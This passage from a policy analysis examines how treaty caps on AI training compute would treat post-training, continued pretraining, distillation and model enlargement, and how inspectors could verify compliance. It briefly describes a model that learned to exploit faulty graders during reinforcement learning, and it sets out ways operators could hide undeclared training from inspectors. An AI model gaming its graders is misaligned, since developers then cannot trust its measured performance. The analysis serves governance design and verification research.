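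These pauses are awkward for supporters of a pretraining-only cap, because when the two companies became worried about their own models, they stopped reinforcement learning, which such a cap would not have limited. A pause like theirs would also have the opposite effect on skills from a pretraining cap, because pretraining engineers could keep working while the reinforcement-learning team waited.

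The pauses are weaker evidence about how a treaty should work. Each company could see its own environments and decide which were risky. A foreign inspector would have to judge the risk of thousands of unfamiliar tasks, and the developer would have a strong incentive to describe them as harmless. The pauses were also too short to affect anyone's skills.

### How two existing laws count

No law in force caps training compute as these proposals would, but some laws use it to determine who has legal duties, so they have had to specify how later training counts.

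California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later applies. The example model starts at 3 × 10^25 operations, so it would exceed the threshold after another 7 × 10^25, which would take more than two years of reinforcement learning on the laboratory's cluster. The developer would then have duties such as reporting serious safety incidents, but could keep training.

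The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, also from 2025, use a relative test for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally takes on a provider's legal duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the example model, a third is 10^25 FLOP, or 117 days on the cluster. The MIRI draft would ban a run one hundredth of that size.

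A relative test makes sense for assigning responsibility, because a company that has done a quarter of all the training has helped to make the result. It would work badly as a cap, because it would allow the most further training on the models that already have the most compute behind them. The rule would allow 10^24 FLOP on DeepSeek-V3, a third of its pretraining compute, and ten times as much on the example model. A fixed limit tends to allow less training on larger models, because each token takes more FLOP. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer could generate and train on 338 billion tokens with DeepSeek-V3, but only 125 billion with the example model.

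If a modifier can't know how much compute the original model took, the European guidelines have it use a third of a fixed legal threshold instead. A cumulative cap could similarly count a standard amount of prior compute for any retained model whose owner couldn't document its training.

### The practice each allowance would give

How much practice a team gets at recovering from failures depends mainly on chip-hours. The next table uses Llama 3's rate of one interruption per 50,700 chip-hours. For pretraining, it assumes 40% utilisation. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 18% of the chips belong to the trainer, as in Beam's system at its largest, and counts only interruptions that would stop it.

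| Permitted run | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 H100s | Interruptions to the synchronised job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning | 281,000 | 28 hours | About 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning | 28.1 million | 117 days | About 100 |
| 10^24 FLOP of pretraining | 702,000 | 70 hours | About 14 |

A 28-hour run would keep the training code working and give engineers some practice with low-precision errors. It would be too short for them to track down many rare bugs or gain much from speeding up the code. Using 1,000 chips instead would stretch the run to almost 12 days and give them more time to watch it and respond. But the total chip-hours would stay the same, so they would still expect only about one interruption, and they would be working on a much smaller cluster.

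With 10^25 FLOP, the team would get nearly all the practice that large-scale reinforcement learning can offer, mainly in keeping a large system running and finding its faults. The same would be true under a pretraining-only cap or a high cumulative one. Under a low cumulative cap with no exemption, the team could not train its old model at all, so its engineers would learn a lot about serving the model to customers but very little about changing it.

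Surprisingly, the MIRI draft, in the last row of the table, allows ten times as much compute for pretraining a new model as for a reinforcement-learning run on an old one. A team that used this allowance would practise planning skills that get little practice in post-training, and would deal with more interruptions to a synchronised job. The draft could therefore preserve a fair amount of pretraining skill despite being very strict about post-training, though only on small models and with approved methods.

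Aguirre's limit would leave even more room, because a laboratory with a licence could pretrain a new model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP and would not need to rely on post-training for practice.

### Capability growth and safety fixes

The strongest argument for a loose rule on post-training is that developers need to repair their models. When users find ways around a model's safeguards, or a model turns out to cheat on tasks, developers usually fix the problem with more training. A rule that blocked this training could make the world less safe while the faulty model stayed in use.

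Most such repairs need very little compute. Fine-tuning the example model on 100,000 corrected answers of 5,000 tokens each would take 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 3% of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. A million rollouts averaging 2,000 tokens would take 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Developers could also add instructions to the model's prompt, which the draft doesn't count as training because it leaves the weights unchanged.

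A low cumulative cap without an exemption would forbid even the smallest of these training runs, because the model would already be over the limit. There seems to be little reason to forbid runs that small. An allowance of 10^22 FLOP per repair would be more than enough for either example.

Some flaws might be much harder to remove, such as a habit of exploiting faulty graders that the model learned during a 10^25 FLOP reinforcement-learning run. A short correction might teach it to avoid only the tricks the developer had found. Repeating the run from an earlier checkpoint with better graders could be more reliable, but it would take another 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit. The developer would then have to return to the older version or keep using a model with a known flaw.

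The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues might allow a large repair through an exception. The technical authority could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. Safety training isn't on the list, though it could fall under the last category. Either the United States or China could veto an exception, and each might suspect that a large repair would also make the other's model more capable. That suspicion would be reasonable, since repeating a run with better graders would probably improve the model's real performance too.

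At the small end, a repair can take about as much compute as a major gain in capability. If the low estimate for R1-Zero is right, an allowance of 10^22 FLOP would cover both a routine safety fix and the training that produced one of the first well-known reasoning models. Lowering the limit would stop some of the gains, but better methods would soon bring others under it. Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation that made fine-tuning much more effective could arrive with little warning and pose a major risk to the agreement. A compute limit on post-training therefore needs to be paired with tests of the model's capabilities before and after training, even for runs that are now too small to need approval.

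Hardware might allow a compromise for large runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe model locking, which they estimate is one to five years away. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, so researchers could train and test the model, but nobody could release it or move it elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. A laboratory could then attempt a large repair, or keep its engineers in practice, and outsiders could examine the result before anyone deployed it. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that locking wouldn't prevent the developer from misusing the model internally. It also wouldn't lengthen breakout time, because a state that seized the chips or the key would have a stronger model ready to use.

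The need for safety fixes justifies a small allowance for ordinary repairs and an exceptional procedure for large ones, but not routine runs of 10^25 FLOP. A government that permitted such runs would have to accept the growth in capability, either because it wanted that growth or because it wanted to keep engineers in practice. If practice is the only goal, small pretraining runs seem better. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have a thirtieth of the example model's pretraining compute, so it would probably be much weaker than the laboratory's existing model, and the team could delete it after learning what they needed.

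## Training that is hard to classify or to verify

A limit on post-training works only if engineers and inspectors agree on what post-training is. They could easily classify a month of pretraining from random weights or a day of reinforcement learning on a retained model. Several other kinds of training fall between these two, and a laboratory under a cap would have good reasons to use them.

### Continued pretraining

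The laboratory whose retained model has 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens could collect another 5 trillion tokens of recent text and code, load the old weights and train the model to predict the new text. This would take 6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or just under nine days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

By the end of pretraining, engineers have usually lowered the learning rate to a small fraction of its peak. When the new run starts, they have to raise it again before the model can learn much from new text. If they raise it too far, the model loses some of what it learned in pretraining. Mixing old data with the new limits this loss, but the team has to decide how much old data to use.

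After that, the work is nearly the same as pretraining, and much closer to it than reinforcement learning is. The whole cluster runs one synchronised job, the engineers watch a loss curve, and someone has to choose trillions of tokens to train on. In a long run of this kind, engineers would regularly use the first nine of the twelve pretraining skills and get some practice in predicting the loss and setting hyperparameters. They would miss only the early weeks of training from random values.

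Such a run is pretraining if rules classify it by its method, but can be post-training if they classify it by whether the model predates the agreement. Scher and colleagues treat any training of such an older model as post-training, so their limit of 10^23 FLOP would end the run after 167 billion tokens, or about seven hours. If a cap covered only pretraining from random weights, the laboratory could train on all 5 trillion tokens and then start on another 5 trillion. Under a cumulative cap, the run would add a tenth to the model's total, bringing it to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

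Continued pretraining is the hardest case because it gives engineers the best practice they can get on a retained model, but it also improves what may be the laboratory's strongest model. Unlike training a small new model, it can't give them practice without advancing frontier capabilities, so a government has to decide whether it cares more about limiting capabilities or keeping the team in practice.

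There is no natural gap in the amount of training data where a treaty could separate pretraining from later training. Fine-tuning might use half a billion tokens, the second stage of Olmo 3's training used 100 billion, and continued pretraining can use trillions. Treaty writers could still count any next-token training on more than, say, a trillion tokens as pretraining, but developers would then have a reason to stay just below that threshold and choose their text more carefully.

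The MIRI draft has a similar problem even with new models. It defines pretraining as the run that initially optimises a model's parameters, before any adaptation to a particular task. A second stage of training on general text could count as part of that run or as post-training.

### Enlarging a retained model

A developer can also make an old model bigger and keep training it. In a typical language model, each layer adds its output to the numbers passing through, so engineers can insert new layers that initially output zero. The enlarged model behaves exactly like the old one until training changes the new parameters. Another method copies part of each layer several times to make a set of experts, and adds a router to choose between them.

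Doubling the example model to 200 billion active parameters and training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 35 days on the cluster. The team would practise setting hyperparameters for a new size and dividing a larger model among its chips, two things that continued pretraining leaves out. If the engineers had made experts by copying, the experts would start out identical and would have to become different without a few of them taking most of the tokens. Arcee had a similar problem with Trinity Large.

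Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos to list model expansion and the reuse of parts of existing models among the gaps in today's training-compute thresholds. The MIRI draft could have the same gap. If an enlarged model still counts as a model from before the agreement, its developer may train it on only 83 billion tokens. If it counts as a new model, the allowance is ten times larger, and the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the old weights is not counted. A pretraining-only cap would raise the same question, since only some of the parameters are new.

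The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) avoid this by adding the compute that trained any existing weights to the cumulative total of a new model built from them. The enlarged model's total would therefore be 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever its developer called it. A treaty could use the same test to determine a model's age, so that any model containing retained weights would count as a retained model.

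Counting the compute used to train the weights a model was built from can overstate what the model can do. If a developer averaged the weights of two models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, the total would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that merging models doesn't raise their capabilities in proportion. For a cap, overcounting is probably the better mistake. It would forbid some harmless merged models, whereas leaving out the earlier compute would allow some very capable models made by enlarging older ones.

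### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation can leave the retained model unchanged and use it to teach a new one. Suppose the example model writes a trillion tokens of explanations, worked problems and code, and the laboratory trains a new model with 20 billion parameters on them, starting from random weights. Training the new model, the student, takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes more, about 2 × 10^23, because the teacher is five times the student's size. The student's total could then be any of three figures:

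- **Training the student only:** 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- **Training the student and generating the text:** 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the total under the Commission's guidelines if the text is private.
- **Everything behind the text, including the teacher's own training:** about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the total under Aguirre's proposal.

The last figure is about 250 times the first. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gets the last figure by counting every computation whose result could have affected the model's output. This is reasonable because a student model can pick up abilities that took far more compute to create than its own training did.

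But the rule is hard to apply to ordinary web pages, because models have written many of them. Applied strictly, it would require a developer to add to its own total the training compute of every model that had contributed a page to its data. Aguirre stops the count where a person has significantly changed the material, but nobody could check that for trillions of tokens.

The European Commission does not count the teacher's training toward the student's compute total. It also excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic text, because developers may be unable to tell that text from other public text. As a result, generating the trillion tokens in the example would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's total if the laboratory kept them private, but nothing if it published them.

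Under the MIRI draft, the student is a new model, so the laboratory could train it with up to 10^24 FLOP if inspectors approved. The draft's definition of a training run doesn't mention teachers, but its list of approved techniques could exclude distillation from strong retained models, which would avoid the question of how to count it. A pretraining-only cap would count the student's run as pretraining and might well leave out the teacher.

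For the engineers, this is a small pretraining run with an unusual dataset. They start from random weights, fit loss curves and choose hyperparameters. They learn less about data, because they write prompts and filter answers instead of sorting through web text. A government that wanted to preserve engineers' skills without spreading capability would do better to allow small runs on ordinary text, since a distilled model may be much stronger than one would expect from its own training compute, and may take little compute to run.

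### Reinforcement learning on pretraining text

Microsoft's *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the kind of text used in pretraining. The model reasons before it predicts the next token, and gets a reward if its prediction matches the text. Any document can then supply problems with checkable answers, so a laboratory would depend less on finding tasks and building graders.

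The method uses far more compute per predicted token than ordinary pretraining. Suppose the example model makes eight attempts at each prediction, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. Generating a token of reasoning and training on it takes 8 FLOP per parameter, so one prediction takes 8 × 1,000 × (8 × 10^11) = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP. Ordinary pretraining takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, about a ten-thousandth as much. With 10^23 FLOP, the laboratory could train on only about 16 million predictions, so it would have to choose which tokens were worth reasoning about.

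A pretraining-only cap would need to specify whether the data or the method decides what counts as pretraining. The MIRI draft's definition of pretraining includes reinforcement learning that comes before any adaptation to particular tasks, so the same method would count as pretraining in a new model and post-training in a retained one. A cumulative cap would add the FLOP to the total in both cases.

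How this training is classified matters less for engineers' skills than it does with continued pretraining. With a retained model, the system would still consist of generators and a trainer. Engineers would use much the same skills as in other reinforcement learning and get a little extra practice in choosing text.

### Many runs below the limit

The MIRI draft limits each training run, but it isn't obvious where one run ends and the next begins. A laboratory could update its model repeatedly, each time starting from the latest weights and using just under 10^23 FLOP. A hundred updates would add up to about 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times what the draft allows in one post-training run. Developers have ordinary reasons to update their models often, and Erben and colleagues warn that continuous and multi-stage training is making it increasingly unclear what counts as a separate run.

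The draft partly addresses this by including large hyperparameter searches and repeated self-play in its definition of a training run, since both can involve many separate jobs. An authority could likewise treat a chain of updates to the same weights as one run. It would know about updates above 10^22 FLOP, which need approval, but laboratories wouldn't have to report smaller ones. A yearly allowance for each retained model, or a running total of all training on it since the agreement, would cover updates of every size, as a cumulative cap does automatically.

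If the authority allowed chains of short runs, they might suit engineers better than one long run. A hundred short runs would involve about as many hardware interruptions as one long run of the same total size, but the team could fix its code and replace bad tasks between runs. The draft hardly allows such changes during a run. Each run would need its own approval, however, so slow approvals could cancel out this advantage.

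### Whether rollouts count

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, generating rollouts takes a quarter of the compute, or 40% if the system discards half of what it generates. Counting rollouts can therefore push a run that is just under a limit over it.

Other methods use far more compute on generation for each update. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, compared with 10^11 to train on the result. A rule that counted only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute. A similar rule for language models would favour methods that search heavily and update rarely.

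Erben and colleagues would count a computation as training if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because they are attempts by the model being trained and would be much less useful for training a different one. Creating a standard dataset that any developer could reuse would not count. This rule seems sensible, and it makes AlphaGo Zero's games part of its training.

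The table compares the three sets of rules. Some entries are interpretations, because Aguirre's rules and the MIRI draft don't cover every case.

| Computation | MIRI draft | Aguirre | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts for training | Probably counts | Counts | Counts if the data is private |
| Generating rollouts that a program then discards | Unclear | Probably counts | Counts if the data is private |
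| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Training a reward model to score answers | Counts as a separate run | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Trial runs that people reject | Count if they are part of one large search | Don't count | Don't count |

In the Commission's example of discarded data, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. This applies to the cumulative total, which the Commission uses to decide whether a model may pose a systemic risk. For other models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, which might exclude rollouts.

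Aguirre excludes trial models that people reject, but a program that discards rollouts involves no human judgement. A discarded rollout probably counts, because a different score could have led the program to keep it and so changed the model.

Text generated for customers can also become training data. Suppose the example model generates a trillion tokens for customers, which takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the laboratory later selects a thousandth of the answers for fine-tuning. If generating all the answers counted as training, including the unused ones, the laboratory would have used twice the MIRI draft's post-training limit. A fairer rule would count only text that the laboratory generated for training. Inspectors would then have to establish why the text was generated, which is much harder than counting tokens.

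Accounting rules written for large totals are also very loose when applied to small limits. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute accurate to within 30%. For the example model, 30% is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 90 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. Erben and colleagues found that two standard ways of estimating compute, one based on hardware use and the other on the model's size and data, differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Inspectors therefore couldn't detect an extra 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning from a declared cumulative total and would have to measure the post-training itself.

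### Telling reinforcement learning from serving

When a laboratory declares a run and hands over its code and data, inspectors can see what kind of training it is. It is harder for them to check a claim that the chips are only serving customers, because most of the chips in a system like Beam's would run the same kind of software whether the system was training a model or serving one.

With 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than serving does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow connections could let chips run a model but not train one. This would prevent continued pretraining, and it would also prevent the trainer in a large reinforcement-learning system from updating the model's weights.

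Slow connections would hinder the generators much less, since they mainly need occasional updates to their weights. A connection of 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the MIRI draft treats separate servers as one cluster, could deliver a full set of Beam's weights in a little over five minutes. Inspectors would therefore need to look for the trainer and for repeated data transfers roughly as large as the model.

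The weights are probably a better clue. A model that only serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks, while a reinforcement-learning system replaces them throughout the run. A trusted device could read the weights on randomly chosen servers, compute a short digital fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprint of the registered model. A mismatch would show that the server wasn't running the registered model, but not how much training had taken place or of what kind.

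Automatic classifiers are less suited to detecting post-training than their accuracy suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using signals such as power consumption and network traffic have distinguished AI training from other kinds of computing, such as scientific simulations, with 95% accuracy. Distinguishing rollout generation from serving should be harder, because the two look much more alike than training and simulation do. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who try to disguise their work.

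Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would raise many false alarms. If ten jobs in 1,000 were training and the classifier was right about 95% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten training jobs and about 50 others. The flags could still help inspectors decide where to look first, but inspectors couldn't accuse anyone based on a flag alone.

The MIRI draft also provides for reruns, in which the operator declares what its chips have done and the authority repeats some of that work to check the declaration. For serving, inspectors could feed a sample of recorded requests to the registered model and see whether it produced the same text. They would need the random numbers used to choose each token, and would have to allow for the small rounding differences that also cause training-inference mismatch. If 1% of the work were undeclared training, inspectors who checked 300 pieces of work at random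 would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one that was undeclared training.

That calculation assumes that inspectors can sample from everything the chips did. An operator could leave the undeclared training out of its records, so someone has to measure total use independently. H100s already have counters for the operations they perform, but Ansari considers them weak evidence when an operator is determined to cheat, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

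Until then, the MIRI draft would rely heavily on inspectors at each site, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the authority couldn't verify. The authority might find it simpler to physically separate training from serving customers. A laboratory could serve customers on a large cluster with slow connections and do its approved training on a small, closely watched one. Its engineers would then get no practice at training on thousands of chips, even if the laboratory owned tens of thousands.
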